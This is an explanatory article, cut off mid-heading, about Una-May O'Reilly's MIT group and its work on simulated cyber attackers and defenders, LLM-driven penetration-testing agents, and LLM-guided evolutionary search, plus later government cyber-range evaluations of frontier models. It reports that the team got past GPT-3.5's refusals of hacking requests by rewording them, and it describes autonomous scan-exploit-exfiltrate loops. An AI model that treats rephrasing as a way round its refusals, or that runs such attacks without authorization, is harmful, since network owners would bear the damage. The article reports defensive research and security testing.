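# Una-May O'Reilly on how large language models change cyber threat testing

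## O'Reilly's research on attackers and defenders before language models

Una-May O'Reilly is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who builds software models of cyber attackers and defenders. She founded ALFA (short for Anyscale Learning For All), a research group that she still runs at the university's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Much of the group's work relates to threat testing, or penetration testing, in which an organization attacks its own network, or hires someone to, to find weak points before criminals do. Since 2023, ALFA has also run parts of such attacks with large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and write text or code in response to prompts. The ideas behind this work predate LLMs and come at least as much from evolutionary biology as from computer security.

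### From evolving programs to tax shelters

O'Reilly earned her doctorate at Carleton University in Canada in 1995, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Una-May O'Reilly*. Her dissertation was on genetic programming, and Woods (2025) quotes her in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Adversarial Intelligence, and Cybersecurity* as saying that she "was trying to evolve code."

In this procedure, a computer generates a batch of random candidate programs, runs each one and scores how well it does the job. It keeps the better ones and makes new candidates from them, either by changing a piece at random (mutation) or by swapping pieces between two of them (crossover). Then it scores the new batch and repeats the process, often for many generations. Any search that works this way is an evolutionary algorithm, whether or not the candidates are programs. Before security became its main focus, ALFA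 used the same method to place turbines in wind farms, as MIT News' *Evolutionary approaches to big-data problems* reported in 2015. Users need a way to score candidates, but they don't have to know beforehand what a good answer looks like. The search wastes a lot of computation, and O'Reilly concedes in her research statement, *Una-May O'Reilly*, that neither evolution nor its computer imitation is efficient. She is interested in evolution because it produced intelligent organisms at all.

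A wind-farm layout that produces more power today will also produce more tomorrow, but a tax audit procedure can stop working because evaders react to it. Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, give the example of BOSS, a widely marketed American tax shelter that the authorities eventually disallowed. After auditors changed their procedures to catch it, promoters brought out a variant, "Son of BOSS", that the new procedures missed.

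With researchers at the MITRE Corporation, O'Reilly and Erik Hemberg, her long-standing collaborator at ALFA, built a model of this chase called STEALTH. It has a population of tax schemes, each a sequence of transactions among taxpayers and partnerships, and a population of audit score sheets, each a way of rating how suspicious a set of transactions looks. The software works out a scheme's tax consequences from rules the team wrote to represent partnership law. A scheme's score is the deductible loss it creates on paper multiplied by its chance of escaping an audit, and the score sheet it faces gets the negative of that number. Each population then goes through selection and variation as before. An algorithm like this, in which each population is scored by how it does against the other, is called coevolutionary.

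In the experiments the two sides oscillated, as predators and prey do in biological models. STEALTH needed no taxpayer records, whereas a detector trained on labeled past cases can only recognize kinds of abuse that someone has already caught. The demonstration centered on one named scheme, iBOB, which artificially raises the official cost of an asset to shrink the taxable gain. The results are decent evidence that the model reproduces the back-and-forth between the two sides, but much weaker evidence that it would help a tax authority anticipate a shelter nobody has invented yet, which was the larger hope.

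O'Reilly told Woods that the tax project got her thinking about adversaries in general and where else her algorithms could replicate them. Cybersecurity was an obvious candidate.

### The attackers she wants to replicate

O'Reilly calls what she is trying to build artificial adversarial intelligence. In a January 2025 interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, she described adversarial intelligence as the specialized intelligence that attackers use. Attackers build technical tools and pick the right one for the target. Their attacks have several steps, and at each step they learn something, fit it into their picture of the situation and decide what to do next. The artificial version replicates that thinking on a computer, together with the learning and adaptation that turn a series of attacks into an arms race. MIT Sloan's *What is artificial adversarial intelligence?* defines the term more narrowly,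 as an approach to cyber defense. O'Reilly does intend it for defense, since a network's owners can practice against an artificial attacker, but her idea of adversarial behavior is broader. Her research statement includes viruses and their hosts, and squirrels and the owners of bird feeders.

O'Reilly sorts human attackers along what she calls a competence spectrum. At the bottom are script kiddies, who launch well-known attack programs across the internet and hope to hit a machine whose owner has been careless. In the middle are cyber mercenaries, who are organized and better resourced, and target companies with ransomware or extortion. At the top are the groups behind advanced persistent threats (APTs), sometimes with state support. These groups may choose a target strategically, move slowly and quietly enough to evade defenses, and plant evidence that points to another hacker.

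Script kiddies and APT groups differ most visibly in their tools. Script kiddies use what anyone can download, while APT groups have private tools and may hold zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. But Stephen Moskal, a postdoctoral researcher in O'Reilly's group, put more weight on judgment in a talk for a general audience in about 2024. In MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Byte Bites with Stephen Moskal Transcript*, he says that he could give a beginner every tool there is and the beginner would still be stuck at "okay, now what?" A competent attacker has a sense of where they are in the network, which machine is worth attacking, and when to attack, such as on a holiday when staff are away. They also adapt when a defender blocks them, and they avoid drawing attention. Moskal offers this list as opinion, and it would be hard to confirm because, as he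 also says, the best attackers are never seen.

*LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* (Moskal, Laney and colleagues, 2023), which O'Reilly co-wrote, draws a similar contrast in terms of planning. Less skilled attackers copy commands from web tutorials and run them in quick succession without fully understanding them, so they rarely chain many steps together. Sophisticated attackers may spend months or years developing a tool for one system. But attackers at every skill level repeat the same kind of loop of looking, interpreting and choosing the next action. This suggests that better advice at each turn of the loop would make a weak attacker stronger.

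Security people describe an attack as a sequence of stages called a kill chain. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out which machines exist and what software they run. In the next stage, exploitation, the attacker uses a flaw in that software to get in. The attacker then works toward the objective, which is often exfiltration, or copying data out. Real attacks do not always follow this order. MITRE ATT&CK, a much more detailed catalogue, lists the techniques that attackers use at each stage.

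Threat testing often pits a red team, which plays the attacker, against a blue team, which defends. The practice comes from the military, where planners tested a defensive plan by having colleagues try to defeat it. In a network, the two teams see very different things. The blue team gets alerts and logs, gigabytes of them a day by Moskal's account and full of false alarms. It has to guess at the reasoning of whoever set them off. A simulated red team is attractive because its builders can watch both sides.

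### RIVALS

ALFA ran such simulations mainly with RIVALS, which Garcia, Lugo and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Investigating Coevolutionary Archive Based Genetic Algorithms on Cyber Defense Networks* as a tool for developing network defenses. By 2020 it had grown into a general framework, which O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020) describe at the end of a survey of the field in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*. They found a good deal of evolutionary work on security but only a modest number of projects that evolved executable behavior in two competing populations. They argue for combining genetic programming with competing populations because attackers and defenders have to act against each other, and genetic programming evolves candidates that a computer can run.

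An attack in RIVALS is a sentence in a small artificial language. The researchers write a grammar that fixes what the sentences may contain, such as which server to knock out and for how long, and the algorithm evolves strings of integers that select among the grammar's options. Defenses work the same way. The software installs a defense on a model network, starts the network's "mission" (the work the network exists to support), launches the attack, and measures how much of the mission was completed and the resources each side used. To model a new kind of attack, the researchers replace only the grammar, the model network and the scoring rule.

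The group built three scenarios on this base. In DIFFRACTED, an attacker launches denial-of-service attacks on a peer-to-peer network, overwhelming servers until they stop answering. In the simple version, the attacker picks servers to disable, and the defender picks one of three ways to route messages around them.

AVAIL concerns malware that spreads from device to device. The standard advice is to divide a network into enclaves to contain infections, but more enclaves make ordinary work slower, and it isn't obvious how many to use. Given four enclave layouts, the framework generated strong attack patterns that the researchers had not identified in advance. It also found placements of devices and sensors that kept delays low under those attacks.

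DARK-HORSE starts when an attacker who has taken over one machine begins to scan for others. The defender shows the attacker a false map of the network and scatters decoy machines, or honeypots, across it. The attacker chooses which addresses to scan, how many and how fast. Evolutionary search found defensive configurations that detected scans significantly better, and scanning patterns with a better chance of evading detection.

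Getting a usable answer from coevolution was difficult. With 100 attackers and 100 defenders, pairing everyone with everyone takes 10,000 engagements per generation. Pairing each attacker with a single defender takes only 100, but a mediocre attack may then score well because its opponent was weak, and there is no outside standard to correct the error. O'Reilly and colleagues list other ways coevolution can go wrong. One side can become so strong that the other has nothing to learn from, or the two populations can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. An attacker can specialize against a few opponents and neglect the rest, or lose the ability to beat a defense that it used to beat. To help a human designer choose among the results, the group built an add-on, ESTABLO, which collects strong attacks and defenses from many separate runs, plays them all against each other and ranks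 them by several criteria. ESTABLO can only compare candidates that evolution has found, so it cannot supply one that the grammar never allowed.

### What the simulations left out

How much a simulation of this kind can teach a defender depends on how closely it models a real attack, and ALFA's simulations had to leave out a lot. Lugo, Garcia and colleagues (2017), in *Developing Proactive Defenses for Computer Networks with Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms*, say that they "modestly modeled" denial-of-service attacks: the attacker selects a node, which then stops working completely for a limited time. O'Reilly and Hemberg (2018), in *An Artificial Coevolutionary Framework for Adversarial AI*, describe their scenarios as abstract and list "more realistic engagements" as future work.

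The later projects moved closer to whole attack campaigns. Moskal, Hemberg and O'Reilly (2022), in *CyberEvo*, applied evolutionary search to an attacker's knowledge-based behaviors in a campaign. Shashkov, Hemberg and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity*, built a game called SNAPT in which simulated attackers and defenders learn to outplay each other on a network that may have only three devices. Each device has a security state (secure, vulnerable or compromised), a value to the attacker, and a probability that an exploit against it will work. Chance then decides whether each exploit succeeds. Players can learn which device to attack first, and the best-trained attackers learned fairly complex strategies, but the game doesn't model how a break-in is carried out or what it would look like in a log file.

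Moskal, who had worked on this kind of modeling before joining the group, says in the MIT CSAIL Alliances talk that before LLMs the researchers always had to abstract away either the attacker's actions or the network, so that "we can never actually have a real network standing up." This slightly overstates the limitation, since DARK-HORSE ran real scans on an emulated network with Nmap, a standard scanning tool. But its attacker only chose the scan settings, and the software turned the results into a score. No part of the system had to interpret the output to decide the next move.

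Reading the tools' output was a large part of the difficulty. A single Nmap scan can return hundreds of lines, of which perhaps one reveals a way in. Moskal and colleagues point out that finding it had traditionally taken either a human reader or a parser written for that one tool, plus more custom code to relate the findings to the attacker's goal. Repeating this work for every tool an attacker might use was so impractical that an abstract model looked like the only choice. An LLM can read the raw text of a scan, summarize it and propose the next command. Moskal claims this removed the need for abstraction, because an automated attacker could now issue real commands to real software and respond to the results, as the group's 2023 agent did. The machines ran in Docker, which packages software into isolated containers on one computer, and Moskal grants that this is arguably still an abstraction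 of a network.

Abstraction had also made the simulations faster, however, and using an LLM does not restore that speed. O'Reilly and Hemberg cited slow test networks as one of their reasons for using simulation. In Moskal's demonstration, running one exploit in the Docker environment took 200 seconds. At that pace, a generation of 10,000 engagements, run one after another, would take about 23 days.

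## An LLM as the decision-maker of an automated attacker

In early 2023 O'Reilly, Moskal and their colleagues gave ChatGPT the output of a network scan and asked for a summary, which was short and accurate. They then asked how to break into the machine, and ChatGPT replied with valid commands, in order, with the right settings filled in. In the resulting paper, published that October, Moskal and colleagues call their findings "positive and also startling."

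They spent about a month turning the exchange into a program that could run an attack by itself. They rate their expertise as neither naive nor professional, since they had experience of college-level hacking competitions and had studied attackers academically. Other researchers had the same idea at about the same time. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, a 2025 review by Happe and Jürgen Cito, dates the first paper on penetration testing with LLMs to July 2023 and a second, PentestGPT, to August. Happe was the lead author of the first paper.

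### How the loop works

The MIT program is an agent, meaning that it repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one. In the first version, a person wrote the requests to the LLM, ran the commands it suggested and reported back what happened. The team then automated these steps with a controller, ordinary code that fills in request templates, sends them to the LLM and runs the commands that come back. They borrowed the structure from Dasgupta and colleagues, who had used a planner, an actor and a reporter to steer a simulated agent around a two-dimensional world.

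Each turn of the loop takes three calls to the LLM, which in these experiments was GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. In the first call, the controller describes the last action and its result, and the LLM picks a stage (reconnaissance, exploitation or exfiltration) or declares the campaign over. The team wrote down rough conditions for each stage but left some judgment to the LLM, such as whether the agent has "enough" information about the target to start attacking it.

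The second call produces an action. The request lists the tools on the attacking machine and the agent's last action, and specifies that the new action should suit the chosen stage. The reply must contain only commands, because the controller passes them straight to the attacking machine to run. GPT-3.5 refused requests that sounded like illegal hacking, but the team found that rewording them avoided the refusals.

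In the third call, the LLM reads the raw output, summarizes it, and labels the action a success or a failure. After a failure, it also suggests what went wrong and what to try instead. The controller stores the summary and the loop starts again.

The agent depended on the summary because GPT-3.5 kept no memory between calls. Each time, the controller had to resend everything the LLM needed to know, and all of this, plus the reply, had to fit into a window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. A few raw scans could fill that. The agent's record of the attack therefore consisted mostly of summaries, and a detail left out of one could be lost for good, so the team asked the LLM to keep addresses, open ports, services and version numbers in full and let it shorten the rest.

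In the talk that MIT CSAIL Alliances published, Moskal gives another reason, which is that LLMs learn mostly from ordinary English, while a scan is closer to a table. When the group looked at activity inside a model, a raw scan produced a weak response, but with an English summary of the same scan, the model picked out service names much more consistently. Moskal gives no figures for this, but it fits the team's experience that pasting in a command and its output was not enough to get useful advice.

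The LLM also judges whether each of its actions succeeded and whether the whole campaign has reached its goal. The controller's only independent limits are on the total number of actions, on failures and on repetition.

### One easy machine

The team ran the agent in a closed test network of two Docker containers. One held standard attack tools, and the other was a publicly available training machine deliberately built with many security holes. The agent started inside the network and knew the target's address, so it did not have to break in from outside or find a target.

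The agent scanned the target, and the LLM picked a service with a well-known backdoor. The attack on that service gave the agent full administrative control. The agent then gathered sensitive system files into an archive but never managed to send it back to the attacking machine. It stopped anyway, because it had been through the exfiltration stage.

Exfiltration was the least reliable part. The LLM left blanks in its commands where real folder names should have been, and it often tried to send data to a file server that nobody had set up. The team got around the first problem by restricting the agent to files that are in the same place on every Linux system. This made the task easier, because a large part of exfiltration is finding out what is worth stealing on an unfamiliar machine.

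Moskal and colleagues call the demonstration "admittedly primitive" and point out that a novice could have found the same break-in with a web search. The agent saved the effort of finding the commands, adjusting them and interpreting the result. MIT CSAIL's announcement of the talk, *Byte Bites with Stephen Moskal*, is bolder. It advertises an agent that conducts reconnaissance, exploitation and exfiltration "on a real network environment with no human intervention." The 2023 paper did use real software and real commands, but its network had only one target, and the stolen files never left that network.

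### Ten services, ten runs each

One successful break-in could be due to a single easily exploited vulnerability, so the team tested the action-writing step separately. They chose ten services, opened one at a time on the target, and ran the agent ten times on each. A run counted as a success if it opened a command line on the target or obtained login details. The table gives the results Moskal and colleagues report, with the number of different actions the LLM generated in the ten runs on each service.

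| Service open on the target | Runs that gained access | Different actions |
|---|---|---|
| File transfer | 10 | 1 |
| PostgreSQL database | 10 | 2 |
| Chat server | 9 | 1 |
| File sharing | 8 | 1 |
| "Login" port | 8 | 5 |
| MySQL database | 6 | 4 |
| Secure remote login (SSH) | 0 | 2 |
| Older remote login (Telnet) | 0 | 1 |
| Web server | 0 | 1 |
| Mail server | 0 | 1 |

The agent gained access in 51 of 100 runs. Of the other 49, 34 produced an irrelevant or unusable action, 12 produced a command with a syntax error, and 3 ran properly without gaining access. The group studied command writing separately in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025), which is about turning English instructions into commands for Bash, a widely used Linux command line.

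I would not read much into the 51% — it depends heavily on which ten services the team happened to choose.

The LLM proposed the same action in all ten runs for each of six services, even though the team had set it to vary its answers as much as possible. Ten runs on one service are therefore closer to one independent trial than to ten.

The agent did well where a ready-made attack existed for the service itself. It failed on SSH, where it had to get in through a weak password, and on the web server, where it had to get in through a vulnerable web page. Moskal and colleagues say the agent tends to launch exploits and neglect insecure settings that an attacker could find just by using a service. They could not tell whether GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge or their design failed to draw it out.

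The mail server in this setup had no vulnerability to find, but the LLM proposed the same useless attack every time. When no services were open, the LLM did better, always asking for more reconnaissance.

The paper's text and table differ slightly. The text gives three failures on the MySQL database, while the table gives four. A more important discrepancy concerns the "login" port. The table lists eight successes there, but according to the text, this port is not necessarily a weakness, and the LLM was trying attacks meant for other services in case one worked. Those services should not have been open. Without these eight successes, the total falls to 43. The team also writes that it had confirmed a vulnerability in all ten services, which cannot be right if the mail server had none.

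Moskal and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were far from a real attack. GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021, so the agent had no information about later flaws, a serious gap for defenders who need to test against new ones. The network had no defenders, traps or second target, and the design had no good way to decide which machine to attack next. The fixed stages were also a limitation, because a human attacker who happens to find a working credential may simply use it, without first deciding that it is time for a particular stage.

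### Moskal's revised agent

By the time of the talk, in about 2024, Moskal had changed the agent in several ways. The old agent had trouble stopping because it kept concluding that there was more to do. The new one begins each turn by having the LLM compare the objective with the record of past actions and work out what remains. It then chooses a technique with reference to MITRE ATT&CK, whereas the old agent chose among three stages. The LLM also gives its reasons at every step so that a person can inspect them, though a model's stated reasons are not always what produced its answer.

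To give the agent information beyond its training data, the group began connecting it to a database of vulnerabilities and exploits that it can search during an attack. The agent can use new entries without retraining. Moskal adds that a government could let an agent use its secret exploits without putting them into the model. For the defending side, the group added standard monitoring tools to the test network to match each of the attacker's actions with the traces it left in the logs.

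In Moskal's demonstration, the revised agent gets the files out. But Moskal gives no success rates, so it is hard to know how much the changes helped or how often the agent fails. Moskal says the agent still struggles to back up and try another route after a failed action, and that its history grows as it loops. Once inside a machine, it runs a batch of commands to copy out data but doesn't explore, which Moskal thought would take a separate agent.

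### From one machine to many

Larger context windows did not solve the problem of crowded memory. Happe puts typical window sizes at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in 2023 and 64,000 to 128,000 in 2024. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested LLM attackers on networks where the agent had to break into one machine to reach another. They found that accumulating past output still hurt the agents' performance. The agents also pursued irrelevant tasks and got commands wrong.

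Singer and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, responded by giving the LLM less to do. In their system, Incalmo, the LLM chooses a task, such as infecting a particular machine, and specialized software works out the commands. Other components keep track of the network, the possible routes through it and the machines already under control, so the LLM's prompt doesn't have to include all of this information.

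The researchers built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines, some modeled on real breaches. Incalmo reached at least one important machine or piece of data in 37 of them, while the best earlier LLM system did so in 3. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in LLM fees. All of them relied on known types of weakness, and reaching one valuable target is easier than taking over the network. Still, the attacks spanned multiple machines, which the MIT agent could not attempt.

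Incalmo worked with several LLMs, including small ones, and Singer and colleagues found that its design mattered more than model size. This is slightly awkward for the MIT approach. Part of the appeal of an LLM had been that it needed no custom code for each tool, but Incalmo got much better results by putting a good deal of custom code back.

Stronger models have since completed a full attack on a simulated company network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built the network, which it calls The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) report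 that AISI found the same month that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could finish it too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also gives GPT-5.5's score as 3 of 10, and that of a newer version of Mythos Preview as 6 of 10.

These tests kept some of the simplifications of 2023. The agent started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. But the attacks were far longer. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the models' performance was still improving as they approached that limit. AISI also notes that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, which suggests that GPT-3.5's break-ins depended heavily on the choice of target.

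AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 out of 12 times. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

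The models received an objective but no instructions for reaching it. They formed hypotheses about the network's defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-3.5, by contrast, had proposed the same hopeless attack on a mail server ten times. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

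AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the router's configuration let them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The network's computers had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to intrusions, so it is still unclear how these agents would perform against active defenders. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security testing company Irregular, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model scored 100% on Irregular's simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

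## Language models inside evolutionary and coevolutionary search

The 2023 agent could react to a failed command, but it carried nothing over from one campaign to the next, and no defender was adapting to it. O'Reilly had earlier studied how attackers and defenders change over many contests, and her group went on to use LLMs in that research too. Woods reported in July 2025 that O'Reilly was combining coevolutionary algorithms with LLMs to understand how the two sides evolve together.

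### Handing over the steps of evolution

In *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (2024), Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly worked out how an LLM could do each step of genetic programming. It can write the first batch of programs, choose the parents, cross two programs, mutate one, and decide which survive. In principle it can also run the programs and score them, but LLMs were notoriously bad at arithmetic, and none of the earlier code-evolving systems the team surveyed used an LLM to run code.

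At every step, ordinary software fills in a template with the current programs and an instruction, sends it to the LLM and checks the format of the reply. If a mutated program comes back malformed, the software keeps the parent.

Standard genetic programming stores a program as a tree and mutates it by replacing one branch with a random new one. The result still runs, but Hemberg and colleagues call the edit "blind to meaning". An LLM instead rewrites the program as text, using patterns from the human-written code in its training data, and the researchers control the edit only through the prompt. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes such edits as learned proposals rather than blind random changes.

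An LLM can still propose a useless change. In one example from the 2024 paper, the LLM is prompted for a new version of the formula (x0 × x1) + (1 − 0) and returns (x0 × x1) + 1. This is the same formula simplified, so it would get the same score.

The team also ran a small demonstration with GPT-3.5, in which the programs were formulas and the target was x0² + x1². Each run tested 300 candidates. Ordinary genetic programming took a tenth of a second on average. Using the LLM for everything except scoring took about 28 minutes, and using it only to create, cross and mutate formulas took about 12. Errors were most common in selection, probably because that prompt contained so many candidates, and very rare in mutation. The team reported time, cost, formula size and errors, but not which method found better formulas.

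An LLM may still be worth using if its edits are better on average, because the search would then need fewer attempts. Saving attempts hardly matters when testing a formula takes a fraction of a millisecond, but it could matter a great deal in security, where running a single exploit can take minutes, as it did in Moskal's test network.

Hemberg and colleagues acknowledge that the solution to a test problem may already be in the training data, and that an experiment that depends on a company's online model is largely impossible to repeat. They argue for pursuing the approach anyway because the training data contains so much human programming knowledge. They found only 13 reports of such work at the time. The method has since spread well beyond small demonstrations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves code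 with LLMs, to search for new mathematical constructions.

### Red and blue teams in CybORG

*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Liu and colleagues, 2025) brought LLM mutation into the group's security research. The study uses CybORG, a simulator of computer networks and the attacks on them, and starts from CAGE Challenge 4, a public competition in which competitors train only defenders. The MIT team changed the software so that attackers could learn as well.

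The simulated network belongs to a country at war, or close to it, and includes a headquarters, two deployed military networks and a contractor's network. Five blue agents defend everything except the contractor's network. The attacking red team starts there with access to one machine and can grow to six agents, with no more than one in each security zone. A new red agent can appear when a simulated employee opens a phishing email or uses a compromised service. Red agents scan for machines, break into them, gain higher privileges and disrupt services. Blue agents can monitor and analyze machines, set up decoys, remove intruders, restore machines or block traffic.

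Blue's best possible score is zero. Blue loses points, and red gains them, whenever an employee cannot work, no matter which side caused the problem, so a blue team that blocks all traffic lowers its own score. The penalty for some failures is ten times higher in a zone where a mission is under way.

Each agent needs a controller that chooses its next action. Hemberg and colleagues compared two kinds. The first is a table of probabilities in which each row is a situation, such as "red has discovered this machine" or "red fully controls it", and each column is an action. Evolution adjusts the probabilities. Red did better when the probabilities were limited to four values than when they could take any value.

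The second kind is a short program made of if-statements. A blue program might restore a machine if it finds more than one administrator-level file there. As in RIVALS, evolution works on strings of integers that select among a grammar's options. Ordinary mutation changes some of these integers at random.

LLM mutation bypasses the integers. The software sends the program itself to the LLM, with some context and a request to change it, and the LLM returns a rewritten program. Getting sensible rewrites took several attempts at the prompt:

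- The first prompt contained the code and a request to mutate it. The LLM typically inserted functions that did not exist.
- Adding the grammar improved the syntax, but the LLM made only small changes, such as tweaking a variable.
- Asking it to expand the code produced new conditions and if-statements, though the programs still made little sense.
- Telling the LLM to consider itself a cybersecurity expert finally produced what the team judged to be high-quality mutations.

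The team gives no measurements for these stages, so it is hard to say how much the last instruction added. But their conclusion that LLM mutation is very sensitive to the prompt is easy to believe.

### Why a score can fall when nothing has changed

Each population had 10 members and evolved for at least 20 generations. The team repeated each experiment six times, and each simulated attack lasted 75 steps. When one side evolved alone, it faced a fixed opponent that followed a hand-written table. When both sides evolved, every red controller played every blue controller, for 100 pairings per generation. A controller's score was its average over those opponents.

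Suppose, for example, that attacker A scores 8 against one defender and 2 against another, for a mean of 5, while attacker B scores 3 against every defender. In the next generation, a new defender replaces the first and holds A to 0. A's mean falls to 1, although A has not changed. B now ranks above A, so evolution will start to favor B.

The software kept the best controller from each generation, which normally prevents the best score from getting worse. Under coevolution, the best score can still get worse because the opponents are different each time.

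### What the CybORG experiments found

When only one side evolved, it reached higher scores and held them for longer. When both evolved, their peaks were lower, their low points were less extreme, and the scores fluctuated. Some of this is expected from the worked example. A coevolved attacker may score lower because its opponents are better, and it could even be the stronger attacker. Hemberg and colleagues did not test both kinds of attacker on defenders that neither had met, which would be needed to find out. They list this as a limitation and as future work.

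The if-statement programs scored best, about ten times higher than the probability tables. Letting the programs check more facts about the network improved both the best and the average scores, even though it enlarged the search space. Giving each agent on a team its own controller helped with the tables but made little difference with the programs.

Red teams that evolved against a fixed defender scored lower with LLM mutation than with ordinary mutation. When both sides evolved, both scored lower with LLM mutation. This seems odd, because red gains what blue loses, so a weaker red team should help blue. The researchers found that LLM mutation created more invalid solutions, which may partly explain the result.

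GPT-3.5, the LLM in these runs, returned a valid program in 4,201 of 4,552 attempts (92%). Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model that the team ran on its own hardware, did so in 263 of 266 (99%) but took longer to reply. Valid programs aren't necessarily good ones, and the Phi-4 sample is much smaller.

Blue's results against the fixed attacker are of very little use for judging any of the methods, because with both tables and programs, the random controllers at the start always included one with a perfect score of zero. The task was probably too easy. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) tested KEEP, one of the two standard defenders for this challenge. It lost about 191 points per game over full games of 500 steps. In the MIT study, red had only 75 steps to spread from an undefended network and do damage.

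The audit by Rice and colleagues does not cover the MIT study, but it gives two more reasons for caution about the scores. First, the simulator deducts a point each time a blue agent is told to restore a machine. This penalty is missing from the challenge's published reward tables and accounted for 41% of KEEP's losses. Second, the average scores of two identical copies of a defender over the same 100 games could differ by up to 14.9 points by chance. Hemberg and colleagues ran each simulation only twice. Their six trials help, but their graphs omit the variation between trials, so it is hard to tell how reliable the gap between LLM and ordinary mutation is.

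I would not conclude that LLMs are bad at mutation in general. GPT-3.5 was old by 2025, and the grammar, which keeps random edits syntactically valid, may have removed much of an LLM's usual advantage. In *EvoMO-SR* (2026), a system that evolves mathematical formulas, LLM mutation clearly beat a standard random mutation, though that comparison was small too, with five runs on two datasets.

### Digital Red Queen

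*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, January 2026) includes the test on unfamiliar opponents that the CybORG experiments lacked. The study used LLMs to evolve programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. The researchers worked at MIT and the company Sakana AI, and O'Reilly was not among them. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

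In Core War, two or more programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. A program can overwrite its opponents' instructions, copy itself around the memory or search for enemies before attacking. The programs are written in a language that runs only inside the game, so they pose no danger to real computers.

The method starts with one program. In the first round, an LLM repeatedly mutates candidates until the search finds a good opponent for that program. Each later round looks for a program that does well against the starting program and all previous winners, which stay unchanged. To avoid settling on one approach too early, the search keeps the best program of each behavioral type, defined by how much memory a program touches and how many processes it starts.

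Kumar and colleagues first used GPT-4.1 mini to evolve programs against fixed opponents, running a separate search against each of 294 human-written programs. Of these human programs, 96% lost to or drew with at least one evolved program. But a typical evolved program was specialized to its training opponent and could beat or draw with only 28% of the human programs.

The Core War result is a good reason to doubt the high one-sided scores in the CybORG study. An attacker that evolves against one fixed defender may be exploiting patterns in that defender's behavior. CybORG and Core War are too different for the result to show that this happened, but it does show how misleading a training score can be.

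When the opponents accumulated over several rounds, the programs improved steadily against human-written programs they had not trained on, and one beat 80% of its human-written opponents. The number of three-way, rock-paper-scissors cycles also fell by 77% when each new program faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest one.

Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals independently develop similar features, such as eyes. The tendency was weak and visible only across many runs.

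Their main experiments do not compare LLM mutation with random mutation, so they can't settle the question that the CybORG study raised. The researchers do suggest that an LLM might help more in Core War because most random changes to a Core War program break it, so some prior knowledge of what programs look like saves a lot of searching.

Preliminary tests by Kumar and colleagues found no significant benefit from larger models, but using several models may help. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) ran the same method with four newer LLMs that exchanged their champions. With the same total number of LLM calls, the mixed group found a wider variety of programs than one model alone. Its champions also did better against human-written programs.

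Keeping old champions as opponents seems to be useful outside Core War too. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had LLMs rewrite complete strategies for a capture-the-flag game between teams of three boats. Their system added each new champion to the opponent pool, gave extra weight to the hardest opponents, and retested promising strategies in 20 games against every opponent. With the better of two LLMs, its strategies won 62% of games against unfamiliar opponents. The best rival system won 34% with the same LLM, although it used less computing power. Li and colleagues also found that scores from three games per opponent had almost no correlation with scores from 20 to 40 games, so the two repetitions in the CybORG study seem too few.

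### Evolving phishing emails

In the talk published by MIT CSAIL Alliances, Moskal described another contest, between an LLM that writes phishing emails and a detector with a set of rules and warning signs to look for. He wanted to evolve both and see whether this would lead to an optimal policy for detecting phishing. The group does not appear to have published any results from this project.

Phishing suits an LLM better than the CybORG task in one respect, because the search would evolve ordinary text, but the results are harder to score. An email can get past a detector by being so bland or confused that nobody would fall for it, so the writer's score would also have to measure whether the email could fool a person. CybORG can count the employees who are unable to work, but a phishing simulation would need human volunteers or a convincing model of them.

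## What the group expects for attackers and defenders, and what has happened since

O'Reilly and her colleagues have made several predictions about what LLMs will do for real attackers, some jointly and some individually in talks and interviews. Most of the evidence for testing these predictions comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and reports on the criminals and spies it catches misusing them. Anthropic can see what an attacker asked for at each step, which an outside investigator usually can't. But it chooses which cases to report, can't report on attackers it doesn't catch, and sees little of what attackers do with other companies' models.

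### Low-skilled attackers

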